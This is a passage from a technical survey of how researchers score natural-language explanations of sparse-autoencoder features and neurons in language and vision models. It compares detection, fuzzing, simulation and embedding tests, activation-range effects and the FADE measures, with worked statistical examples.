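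Embeddings capture what a text is about, which can have little to do with the token that activates a feature. One feature was active on "plus" in sentences about installation costs, potato bread and a Wonder Woman comic. Its explanation, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation because the simulator correctly predicted activation on "plus". Its embedding score was only 0.43 because the three sentences have no common subject and none of them is about conjunctions. Another explanation, about words for direction, movement or progression, had an embedding score of 0.74 because most of the active texts mentioned motion, but it scored 0.04 on simulation because the simulator predicted activation on the wrong words.

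### Choosing between inputs

In a forced-choice test, the scorer sees two inputs and must choose the one that activates the feature more, so a general tendency to say yes cannot raise its score. If it picks the input in which it sees more evidence for the feature, its accuracy estimates an AUROC without graded answers. This is the ordinary AUROC if the pairs are drawn at random, and the AUROC for a harder comparison if they are chosen for their similarity.

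Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, trace the design to earlier studies of vision models. Participants in those studies saw two images and had to identify the one that strongly activated a unit of the network. Researchers used the participants' accuracy and their agreement with one another to measure how interpretable the network was.

More recently, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, used the design to compare different kinds of explanation. They worked with SAEs trained on two vision models (DINOv3 and SigLIP 2) and four image collections (two of birds, one of cars and one of general objects). For each of 1,000 selected features, they found five pairs of images. The images in a pair had similar overall representations in the vision model but activated the feature to very different degrees. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra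 then predicted which image had the higher activation.

The table gives the range of accuracy over the eight combinations of model and image collection. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Evidence about the feature | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Written explanation | 59.0–74.1 |
| Images with high activation | 61.0–74.7 |
| Images with high and low activation | 67.9–76.9 |
| The same, plus images reconstructed with the feature turned down and up | 69.2–76.2 |

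In every combination, the model predicted activity better from example images than from a written explanation it had produced from such images. Putting the pattern into words evidently lost some information. Adding images with low activation improved its predictions further, because they ruled out properties that strongly activating images happened to share. Gu and colleagues tested each feature on only five pairs, so the score for a single feature moves in steps of 20 percentage points. The results are therefore useful for comparing kinds of evidence but of little use for judging individual features.

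Paulo and Belrose removed the explanation from their test. An evaluator sees five texts with marked tokens, four of which activate a feature, and must find the one that doesn't. Guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. When Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model, they were right 65 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. A version based on text embeddings, which takes less compute, had a correlation of only 0.48 with theirs, probably because the embedding model gave too little weight to the marked tokens.

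This intruder test can help find the cause of a low detection score. If people can find the intruder but the explanation scores poorly, a better explanation may exist. If they can't, the feature may have no pattern that a short explanation could capture.

### Explanations that run as programs

All the tests so far mix errors in the explanation with errors in the scorer. An explanation written as a search pattern avoids this, because a computer applies it the same way to any text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used such patterns to explain features of GPT-2 small in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They wanted to measure precision, which was too expensive with GPT-4 as the scorer. They used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a technique that builds a collection of short token sequences with wildcards.

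The process starts with up to 16 random texts on which the feature is active. For each text, a program cuts tokens from the beginning until it finds the shortest ending that still activates the feature with at least half its original strength. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with a filler (padding) token. If the feature stays active without a token, the program puts a wildcard in its place. Finally, it adds padding at the front to check whether the pattern depends on the tokens' position in the text.

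The finished pattern predicts activity wherever it finds a match. Gao and colleagues measured its recall on another 16 active texts. For a feature that appears in passages about pranks and puns, the pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so its matches were nearly always correct but it missed almost half of the activity. For a feature that appears among digits in dates, chat logs and usernames, precision was 0.06 and recall 0.05.

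Running a pattern takes very little compute, so a researcher can apply it to millions of texts and measure the very small false-alarm rates that determine precision for a rare feature. But a pattern can express only simple sequences, so a low score may mean that the feature is hard to explain, or only that its explanation isn't a token pattern. Gao and colleagues also note that a feature active on a large share of tokens is trivial to explain by this measure.

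Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a richer language for such patterns. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word, and a "field" matches anything in a category, such as colours or politicians' titles. An explanation can put these in sequence, list them as alternatives or restrict them to a context. For example, the explanation for a feature active on times of day followed by "p.m." is a field for times followed by the symbol "p.m.".

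Semantic regexes look like programs, but only their symbols work by plain string matching. A person or a model must judge whether a word belongs to a field or a passage to a context. Boggust and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this, so their scores depend on a language model, unlike scores from token patterns. On tests that included detection and fuzzing, semantic regexes did about as well as ordinary prose explanations.

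The regexes were shorter than prose explanations, with a median length of 41 characters against 139 for prose from a version of the EleutherAI prompt. They were also more consistent. When the explainer was given different samples of the same feature's activity, it wrote identical regexes 33.6 per cent of the time but never identical prose explanations. Boggust and colleagues also asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would activate a feature and one near miss that would not. On 9 of 12 features, the experts distinguished the two at least as well with a regex as with prose.

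### How the scores compare with simulation

Paulo and colleagues computed five scores for the same 800 explanations of Gemma 2 9B features, using 100 active and 100 inactive texts for each. The table gives the Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the explanations.

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
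| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

The scores correlate according to whether they test individual tokens or whole texts. Fuzzing agrees closely with simulation, and both depend on finding the right token. Embedding agrees with surprisal, and both measure how well the explanation fits a whole text. Detection correlates well with everything except simulation. In the figures reported by Paulo and colleagues, simulation has the lowest average correlation with the other scores, at about 0.41 compared with 0.47 for surprisal, although they single out surprisal as the score that agrees least with the others.

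A disagreement between scores doesn't show which is right, so the researchers also compared each score with human judgement. People read 700 texts alongside 81 explanations and rated the fit from 1 (the explanation was unrelated) to 4 (it described the activation of the tokens). The researchers averaged each explanation's ratings over at least five texts. The next table lists these results and the cost of testing 100,000 features on 100 texts each.

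| Score | Spearman correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 with Llama 70B, $6,200 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Simulation | 0.60 | Single pass: $3,600 with Llama, $31,500 with Claude. Token by token: $18,700 and $219,100 |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 with Llama, $5,500 with Claude |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | Not reported |
| Embedding | 0.32 | About $50 with an embedding model |

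Fuzzing, simulation and detection are too close to rank with confidence. With 81 explanations, the 95 per cent interval around fuzzing's correlation of 0.69 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.79, which includes the results for simulation and detection. Surprisal and embedding fall well below it. The rating scale may also favour fuzzing, since the highest mark goes to explanations that account for the active tokens. The ratings cover only texts where the feature is active, so they don't measure how many inactive texts an explanation would also fit. Agreement with them is therefore better evidence about hits than about false alarms.

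The difference in cost is much clearer. With the same model, fuzzing and detection cost between a fifth and a sixth as much as single-pass simulation, and about a thirtieth as much as token-by-token simulation. The gap can be wider in practice because a cheaper model may suffice for the yes-or-no tests. Llama and Claude gave similar detection and fuzzing scores, but simulation scores were higher with Claude, the stronger model. Fuzzing with Llama costs less than a three-hundredth as much as token-by-token simulation with Claude.

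Paulo and colleagues recommend using fuzzing and detection together, to check both the tokens and the contexts. They would use embedding scores first, to quickly separate clearly bad explanations from promising ones. They propose a separate test, based on intervention, for a feature's effect on the model's output.

### How researchers apply the tests

Detection has become a standard way to compare SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes it as one of eight measures and evaluates more than 200 SAEs. A language model writes an explanation from examples with a range of activation strengths. The same model then reads a mix of texts, some that activate the feature at various strengths and some drawn at random, and uses the explanation to predict which ones activate it. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. Karvonen and colleagues note that it is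 often hard to tell SAE designs apart using automated scores of this kind, which is one reason their benchmark includes other measures.

The benchmark has no fuzzing test, so its interpretability score doesn't measure whether an explanation identifies the right tokens. Kurochkin and colleagues used detection and fuzzing to evaluate a new SAE design, with Qwen3-14B as both explainer and scorer. They drew active texts only from the stronger half of each feature's activations, where explanations tend to do better.

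One example shows how lenient the tests can be. The feature is active on phrases that attribute a quotation, such as "said in a statement" and "told" before the name of a website. Qwen's explanation was structural elements in discourse, "including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". Prepositional phrases occur in almost any text, yet the explanation scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. Random inactive texts probably contain few quotations, so the scorer could do well by relying on speech attribution, the one specific part of the explanation. Hard negatives would be a stricter test.

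The number of texts per feature also varies widely. The table's last column gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the true false-alarm rate when a scorer raises no false alarms in the detection test.

| Source | Active texts | Inactive texts | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 3% |
| Kurochkin and colleagues | up to 64 | up to 64 | 5% |
| EleutherAI | 50 | 20 | 14% |
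| *Beyond Token Scale* | 4 | 4 | 53% |

The smallest test comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, who in September 2026 proposed SAEs that work on whole passages instead of single tokens. They scored 1,000 explanations for each type of SAE. For every explanation, a language model judged four active and four inactive texts of 128 tokens each. Their InterpScore is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, averaged over the 1,000 features and multiplied by 100:

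2H(1 − F) / (H + 1 − F)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates. A judge that always answers yes has a correct-rejection rate of zero and so scores zero, whereas its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. The score for pure guessing thus depends on how the judge guesses. A judge that tosses a coin for each answer would average about 43 on this test, because with only four texts of each kind, chance differences between the two rates pull the harmonic mean down. With a very large number of texts, it would score 50. An InterpScore is therefore not directly comparable with a balanced accuracy, or with a harmonic mean computed from more texts.

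With so few texts, the score for an individual explanation is mostly noise. If an explanation's true hit rate and correct-rejection rate are both 0.75, there is still a one in ten chance that all eight answers will be right. Averaging over 1,000 features removes much of this noise, so Wang and colleagues can reasonably use the test to compare types of SAE. A user deciding whether to trust one feature's explanation needs far more than eight texts.

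## How explanations hold up from the strongest to the weakest activations

Explainers often work from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, where its pattern is easiest to see. These are only a small share of the texts that activate the feature, and an explanation that fits them may fail on the rest. Researchers encountered this problem with single neurons before SAEs became common.

### One neuron, several explanations

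Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a Google language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron's activation. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For randomly chosen neurons, they took the ten sentences with the highest activation in a collection and looked for a shared pattern.

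Neuron 221 had a different clear pattern in each of three collections. Its top Quora questions were about what a song means. Its top sentences from the question-answering dataset began with a date and reported an event. Its top sentences from novels described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. On average, the neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

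Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of ten sentences that most activated each neuron, compared with 14 per cent of randomly drawn sets. But they also found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions in BERT's activation space. A pattern among the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so its furthest sentences come from a different neighbourhood. They also checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. It did for 27 per cent of word–neuron pairs in the novels and 23 per cent in the question-answering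 passages, but for only 7 per cent in both. They recommend testing on several datasets.

The choice of dataset matters for SAE features too. Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the features in a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B were never active in ten million tokens of one corpus, compared with only 1 per cent in another corpus closer to the SAE's training data. The explanations' median detection scores were similar for the two corpora, at 0.74 and 0.76, but these scores don't measure whether a feature would get the same explanation from both.

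### Explaining from the top or from the whole range

Paulo and colleagues also tested whether explanations improve when the explainer's examples include weaker activations. They compared three ways of choosing these examples, using more than 500 features. Top sampling takes only the strongest activations, and random sampling draws from all texts on which the feature is active. Stratified sampling sorts the active texts by activation, divides them into ten groups of equal size (deciles) and takes examples from each. The deciles leave out inactive texts, which would otherwise fill all ten groups for a rare feature.

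Random and stratified sampling should give similar results. With 40 examples, stratified sampling takes four from each decile, while random sampling takes four on average and has only a 1.5 per cent chance of missing the top decile. Both methods need enough activations to sample from. About 30 per cent of the features in the larger Gemma SAE were active no more than 200 times in the ten million tokens, which leaves at most 20 activations per decile for writing and testing an explanation.

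Whatever the sampling method, the test used 100 inactive texts and 100 active ones, ten from each decile. The table gives the median scores.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random draws from all active texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

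The differences between sampling methods are small. For each method, the fuzzing and detection scores of the middle half of the features span about 0.2, so scores vary far more between features than between methods.

Although the medians were similar, explanations written from the strongest activations had a lower false-alarm rate but also a lower hit rate than those written from the whole range. Both kinds had lower hit rates on weak activations, but the drop from the top decile to the bottom was larger for explanations written from the strongest activations.

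Which explanation is better depends on how common the feature is in the text where someone will use it. With equal numbers of active and inactive texts, a detection score of 0.74 means that the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by 0.48, and a score of 0.72 means a gap of 0.44. Suppose the whole-range explanation has a hit rate of 0.74 and a false-alarm rate of 0.26, and the top-only explanation has rates of 0.60 and 0.16, all invented to match the two medians. The whole-range explanation scores higher on the test. On natural text, however, precision depends on the ratio of the two rates, which is 2.8 for the whole-range explanation and 3.8 for the top-only one, so a yes based on the top-only explanation would be right about a third more often.

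Top-only explanations did best on embedding scores, which depend only on how well an explanation ranks the texts and use no cut-off between yes and no. This also suggests that some of the disadvantage of top-only explanations in detection may come from a stricter criterion rather than a poorer ability to separate active texts from inactive ones. Alternatively, they may have done best on embedding scores because the strongest examples lead the explainer to name a topic, which an embedding model can match easily.

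An explanation can fail whether it is written from the strongest activations or from the whole range. One feature, active on words such as "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy", shows how the first approach can fail. The explainer described a buffer as something that separates or protects when it saw only the strongest activations. It added the colloquial words and the television character when it saw the whole range. The fuller explanation scored 0.93 on detection and the narrow one 0.74. If the narrow explanation caused no false alarms, the scorer missed about half of the active texts, for a hit rate of 0.48.

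For the other feature, the explanation based on the strongest activations was about food, leftovers and eating, and it scored 0.89 on detection. The explanation based on examples from the whole range was about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and it scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. The test covered all ten deciles, and a score of 0.89 requires a hit rate of at least 0.78, so most of the feature's activity, including much of the weaker activity, did concern food. The explainer did not identify this from the mixed sample.

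Paulo and colleagues point out that when an explanation is written from only the strongest activations, its weakness doesn't show up in a test that uses only the strongest activations too. The top-and-random test sets common in simulation have this problem, since nearly all their active texts come from the top of the range.

### How specific a feature is at each level of activation

A researcher can measure how often an explanation fits within each band of activation strength, rather than averaging over the whole range. Anthropic's researchers call this hit rate "specificity".

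The clearest numbers come from Anthropic's 2023 work on a small one-layer transformer. One of its SAE features responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from the characters without a language model's judgement. Arabic script made up 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 98 per cent among strong activations and 25 per cent among the weakest. Only 0.13 per cent of all tokens in the data were Arabic, so even the tokens that barely activated the feature were about 190 times as likely as the average token to be Arabic.

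The same researchers had an annotator rate features and neurons without knowing which were which. They divided the activation range from zero to the maximum into evenly spaced levels, and the annotator rated each level separately. Stronger activations fitted the overall explanation better. Evenly spaced levels give strong activations more influence than deciles do. For example, if only 30 of a feature's 1,000 activations lie in the upper half of its range, about half of the ratings will concern those 30.

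*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presents a similar case, in which one feature is active mostly on apostrophes and the proportion of apostrophes rises with activation strength. The feature also stays inactive on some apostrophes, so a feature whose strongest activations consistently fit a pattern can still miss some examples of it.

Templeton and colleagues studied more abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet and used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the explanations fitted. Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 (the explanation is irrelevant to the whole context) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the activating text). At high activations, all the texts fitted the explanations well, but the ratings fell as activation weakened. For example, weak activations of a feature for transit infrastructure included mechanical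 instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so we can't generalize from their ratings to a typical feature. Separately, they found that randomly chosen features were more specific than randomly chosen neurons.

### Are weak activations noise?

Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the drop in specificity. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or a feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones. The SAE may also have separated its features imperfectly, directions that are not quite at right angles may interfere with one another, or the explanation may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activation.

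They are not very worried by poor ratings for the weakest activations. They argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without adding much to the SAE's reconstruction error.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique that appeared within weeks of the study, objects to naming features after their strongest activations. It argues that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the median text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. It estimates by eye from a graph that the name fits less than 10 per cent of the feature's activations. The objection matters to anyone who wants to shut a model down when its "code error" feature activates. Most of the alarms could be false, and raising the threshold to remove them would let some real errors through.

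A reply to the critique agrees that the strongest activations shouldn't define a feature, but proposes weighting each activation by its strength, because removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. The reply adds that weak activations still matter because a later part of the model might combine a weak bridge activation with a weak activation of another feature, and the bridge explanation alone wouldn't be enough to understand that computation.

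In vision models, weak activations can matter more in total than strong ones, even if each one matters less. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero and measured the effect on its accuracy and loss. The 0.2 per cent of images with the highest activation accounted for 1.5 per cent of a neuron's total effect. The top 10 per cent accounted for 31 per cent, and the remaining 90 per cent of images accounted for the other 69 per cent. Lower activations can also have a different subject, as in one neuron that responds to snow and skiing at high activation and to dog-like animals at lower activation.

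These percentages don't carry over directly to SAE features. A feature is zero on most inputs, so removing it can only affect the small share where it is active. How that effect divides between strong and weak activations has to be measured separately.

More recent work describes how features differ between strong and weak activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) finds that a neuron's activations for one concept roughly follow a normal curve, with a different centre for each concept. Its method assigns each concept a range around that centre, which a researcher can widen to catch more of the concept or narrow to exclude others. A single threshold can't isolate a concept that lies in the middle of a neuron's range. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) instead allows several descriptions per feature, on the grounds that one often can't cover all its behaviour.

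There is little evidence that weak activations are only noise. Arabic script was far more common than usual even among that feature's weakest activations, and the food explanation held for most of the active texts across all deciles. The reconstruction argument is weaker than it looks, because an SAE's error is a squared distance. Deleting an activation one tenth as large as another adds only about a hundredth as much error, whatever the activation does in the model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a measure dominated by large values can hide large errors elsewhere. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance in its activations, but almost all of that variance lay along one direction, and the SAEs left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

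### How the threshold and the weighting change the verdict

An invented example shows why these choices matter. A feature is active on 100 of 100,000 texts. Like the neuron in ResNet-50, it responds to snow at high activation and mostly to dogs at low activation. Each active text mentions either snow or dogs, and the scorer always identifies which one correctly.

| Activation strength | Active texts | Accepted under "snow" | Accepted under "dogs" |
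|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 2 | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| All active texts | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The explanation "snow" also fits 40 texts on which the feature is inactive, so the scorer answers yes 80 times in all. The next table shows how the scorer's results change with higher activation thresholds for counting a text as active.

| A text counts as active if its strength is | Active texts | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | Precision |
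|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| above 5 | 40 | 28 | 52 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| above 30 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The feature, the explanation and the scorer's answers are the same in every row. Raising the threshold increases the hit rate from 0.40 to 1.00 because the missed texts no longer count as active. Precision falls because weakly active snow texts now count as false alarms instead of hits. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also states the threshold.

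Raising the threshold has the opposite effect when someone uses the feature as an alarm for snow. At a threshold of 0, the feature detects 40 of the 80 snow texts, and 40 of its 100 alarms are correct. At a threshold of 30, all ten of its alarms are correct, but it detects only ten of the 80 snow texts. The critique describes the same dilemma for the "code error" feature.

Weighting texts by activation strength changes which explanation looks better. If every active text counts equally, "dogs" has a hit rate of 0.60 and "snow" has 0.40. The weighted hit rate is the total activation on the accepted texts divided by the total on all active texts, which is 920 here. The snow texts account for 704 of that total and the dog texts for 216, so "snow" scores 0.77 and "dogs" 0.23.

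Counting activations equally is suited to learning what a typical activation means, while weighting them by strength is suited to learning where most of the activation occurs. The hit rates at each level show that the feature has two subjects, which neither score reveals. For "snow", the hit rate falls from 1.00 on the strongest texts to 0.60 on the middle ones and 0.20 on the weakest. Weighting by activation cannot help with false alarms, because when any activity counts as active, the activation on a false alarm is zero.

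## Tests built to expose misses and false alarms

An explanation can fit too many texts or too few. For a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad and, as EleutherAI points out, "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. An ordinary detection test easily catches the narrow explanation because some of the active texts contain "won't stop", which that explanation doesn't cover. The test rarely catches the broad one because its random inactive texts seldom contain "stop".

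### Random texts and broad explanations

Suppose "stop" follows "don't" or "won't" once in 100,000 tokens and appears in other contexts once in 10,000. A detection test uses 100 active texts and 100 random inactive texts, each 32 tokens long. The chance that any inactive text contains "stop" is only 27 per cent. If one does, the broad explanation has a false-alarm rate of 0.01 and a balanced accuracy of 0.995. If 40 of the active texts contain "won't", the narrow explanation misses all 40 and has a balanced accuracy of 0.80.

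On natural text, a yes based on the broad explanation is right about one time in 11, while a yes based on the narrow one is always right. The broad explanation's F1 on this text is 0.17 and the narrow one's is 0.75, so the detection test ranks them in the wrong order.

Smaller tests are even less likely to include a revealing text. The chance falls to 6 per cent with 20 random texts, as in EleutherAI's early version, and to 3 per cent with ten, the number of random inactive sentences *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses per feature. Random sampling remains common. *DECODE* (2026), which scores three explanations for each of 16,384 SAE features, draws its inactive texts at random. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive texts needs refinement.

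### Writing texts that fit the explanation

A researcher can write texts that fit an explanation instead of waiting for a rare counterexample to turn up. Huang, Geiger and colleagues did this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They counted about 1,700 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and drew 300 of these at random. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron is active on every text that fits it and on no others.

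To look for false alarms, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each one into a sentence. They then checked whether the neuron was active on those words. To look for misses, they searched a large corpus for token sequences on which the neuron was active, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the explanation. A neuron counted as active if its highest value on the word or phrase was above zero. GPT-3.5 made mistakes about spelling because it reads tokens rather than letters, so the researchers used a program to judge explanations about spelling. They also checked the sentences by hand, found that more than 95 per cent were valid, and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

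Precision was 0.64, so the neurons were inactive on about a third of the texts that fitted their explanations. Recall was 0.50, meaning the explanations fitted only half of the texts on which the neurons were active. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. One neuron, explained as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday". Another, explained as responding to words related to colour, was inactive on "magenta" but active in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

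These results depend partly on the threshold. OpenAI's explainer received only the strongest activations, while the search for misses could return any activation above zero. The false alarms are harder to explain this way, since a neuron for days of the week should respond at least weakly to "Thursday".

F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. All 300 simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. Simulation scores could therefore still separate good explanations from bad ones across all neurons. But among explanations that score well, a higher simulation score did not indicate a more accurate explanation.

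Huang and colleagues also tried groups of neurons with similar explanations, using a trained linear classifier to combine their activations. With 16 such neurons, F1 rose to 0.73. But 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69, so most of the gain came from giving the classifier more neurons. (A separate experiment, which intervened on the neurons, tested whether they affect the model's output.)

#### The "2000 and 2001" example

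An invented neuron shows how an inaccurate explanation can get a high simulation score. The neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally common, the explanation has a precision of 0.50.

In OpenAI's test, the five texts with the strongest activations all contain "2000", and the simulator correctly predicts activity there. Only a text containing "2001" can reveal the error. If a share q of the texts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance of finding one among the five random texts is

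1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q.

If "2001" appears in one text in 1,000, the chance that a test's random texts include it is 0.5 per cent. In almost every such test, the simulator makes no mistakes and the explanation can score a perfect 1. A researcher would need about 3,000 random texts for a 95 per cent chance of finding "2001" at least once. If a language model instead writes 20 examples of "year 2000 and 2001", about ten should contain "2001", and the neuron will be inactive on all ten.

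This approach requires someone to decide what the explanation covers, which can be difficult. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". A text generator has to use one reading of such phrases, and the measured precision depends on which one.

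### Separating the errors with FADE

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measures several kinds of mismatch separately. It treats the concept in the explanation as the ground truth and the feature's activation as the detector, which is the reverse of a detection test. Its clarity, responsiveness and purity measures concern when the feature is active, while its faithfulness measure concerns the feature's effect on the model's output.

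For clarity, a language model writes texts from the explanation, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these texts with its activations on natural ones. If A is the AUROC for telling the two groups apart by activation, then

clarity = |2A − 1|.

A score of 0 means no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Because the score is an absolute value, neurons whose activation falls when the concept appears can also score well.

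For a rare SAE feature, clarity has a simple meaning. Suppose the feature is active on a share s of the written texts and on none of the natural ones. When a written text is compared with a natural one, the written text has the higher activation with probability s, and otherwise both are zero. Counting ties as half, A = s + (1 − s)/2, and clarity equals s. It is then the share of texts written from the explanation that activate the feature, much like the precision that Huang and colleagues measured. (The formula printed in *FADE* gives ties no credit. Applied literally, it would assign a clarity of 1 to a feature that is never active.)

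Responsiveness and purity use only natural texts. Puri and colleagues draw 500 texts per feature, 50 from those with the strongest activations and 450 from lower parts of the range. GPT-4o mini rates each text 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly expressed and 2 if it is clearly present. The researchers discard the texts rated 1. Responsiveness applies the clarity formula to the remaining texts, using those rated 2 in place of the written ones. Purity is the average precision when the texts are ranked by activation.

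Responsiveness and purity can differ greatly on the same ratings. Suppose that 15 of the 500 texts clearly express the concept, and that 15 unrelated texts have higher activations than any text that expresses it. The concept texts still rank above the other 470, so responsiveness is 0.94. But the 15 highest-ranked texts are all unrelated, so purity is 0.32.

| Measure | What a low value suggests | Example from *FADE* |
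|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Texts that fit the explanation often fail to activate the feature | "Belt", for a feature active on "under someone's belt" |
| Responsiveness | Natural texts with the concept don't have clearly higher activations than those without it | A description that is too broad |
| Purity | Unrelated texts also strongly activate the feature | A feature active on "each" and on many unrelated words |

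The "belt" explanation had low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. The natural texts that activate the feature most strongly do contain the word "belt", and a sample of other natural texts will include few ordinary belts. Responsiveness and purity therefore have some of the same difficulty with broad explanations as a detection test that uses random inactive texts. They are better suited to finding misses, where a feature is strongly active on something its explanation leaves out.

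Puri and colleagues applied the measures to groups of 1,000 neurons or features, each group chosen at random from a single layer. The table compares their explanations with those on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and explanations. All the neurons and features come from Gemma 2 2B or SAEs trained on it.

| Units explained | Source of explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
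| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

SAE features had higher purity than neurons, as expected if they respond to fewer unrelated things. They had lower clarity, especially in the larger SAE. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE divides concepts more finely, which makes it harder for an explainer to name the right one. Better explainers improved clarity only up to a point. On the smaller SAE, it rose from 0.39 with Llama 3.2 1B to 0.61 with GPT-4o.

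Simulation scores predicted these errors poorly. Among the explanations that Choi and colleagues had selected with their trained simulator, Puri and colleagues compared the top 10 per cent by simulation score with the full sample. The top group scored only slightly higher on clarity and responsiveness, and lower on purity. This comparison included explanations with lower simulation scores, unlike the correlation in the GPT-2 XL experiment.

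Rater mistakes may explain some of the low responsiveness and purity. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93 per cent of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, but on only 79 per cent of those GPT-4o rated as clear examples. Clarity doesn't depend on these ratings, but it does depend on how the generator interprets the explanation.

Some explanations fail completely when a language model writes texts from them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia explains as web development instructions. None of the texts written from that explanation activated the feature, but texts about the Dart programming language and particular objects in its code activated it strongly. Another explanation referred to third-person singular verbs, but the feature was active on the word "Hates" in film titles. EleutherAI found similar failures when it had a model write ten examples for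 each of 300 explanations. For a significant fraction of the explanations, none of the examples activated the feature.

### Gaps in the feature itself

If a text fits the explanation but doesn't activate the feature, the feature may have a gap. Tian and colleagues measure such gaps without using explanations.

They search two million tokens for texts that activate each feature and collect 15 excerpts per feature. Ten have the strongest activations, and the other five are sampled with a preference for strong ones. Each excerpt includes ten tokens on either side of the active one. GPT-4.1-mini reads the excerpts and writes ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

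In an SAE with a million features, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Each feature had only ten texts, so chance could explain some of the 82. A feature that responds to 80 per cent of such texts in the long run has a 3 per cent chance of responding to five or fewer out of ten. But its chance of responding to two or fewer is below one in 10,000, so chance is unlikely to explain many of the 23. Across all the tested features, the correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability score was only 0.24.

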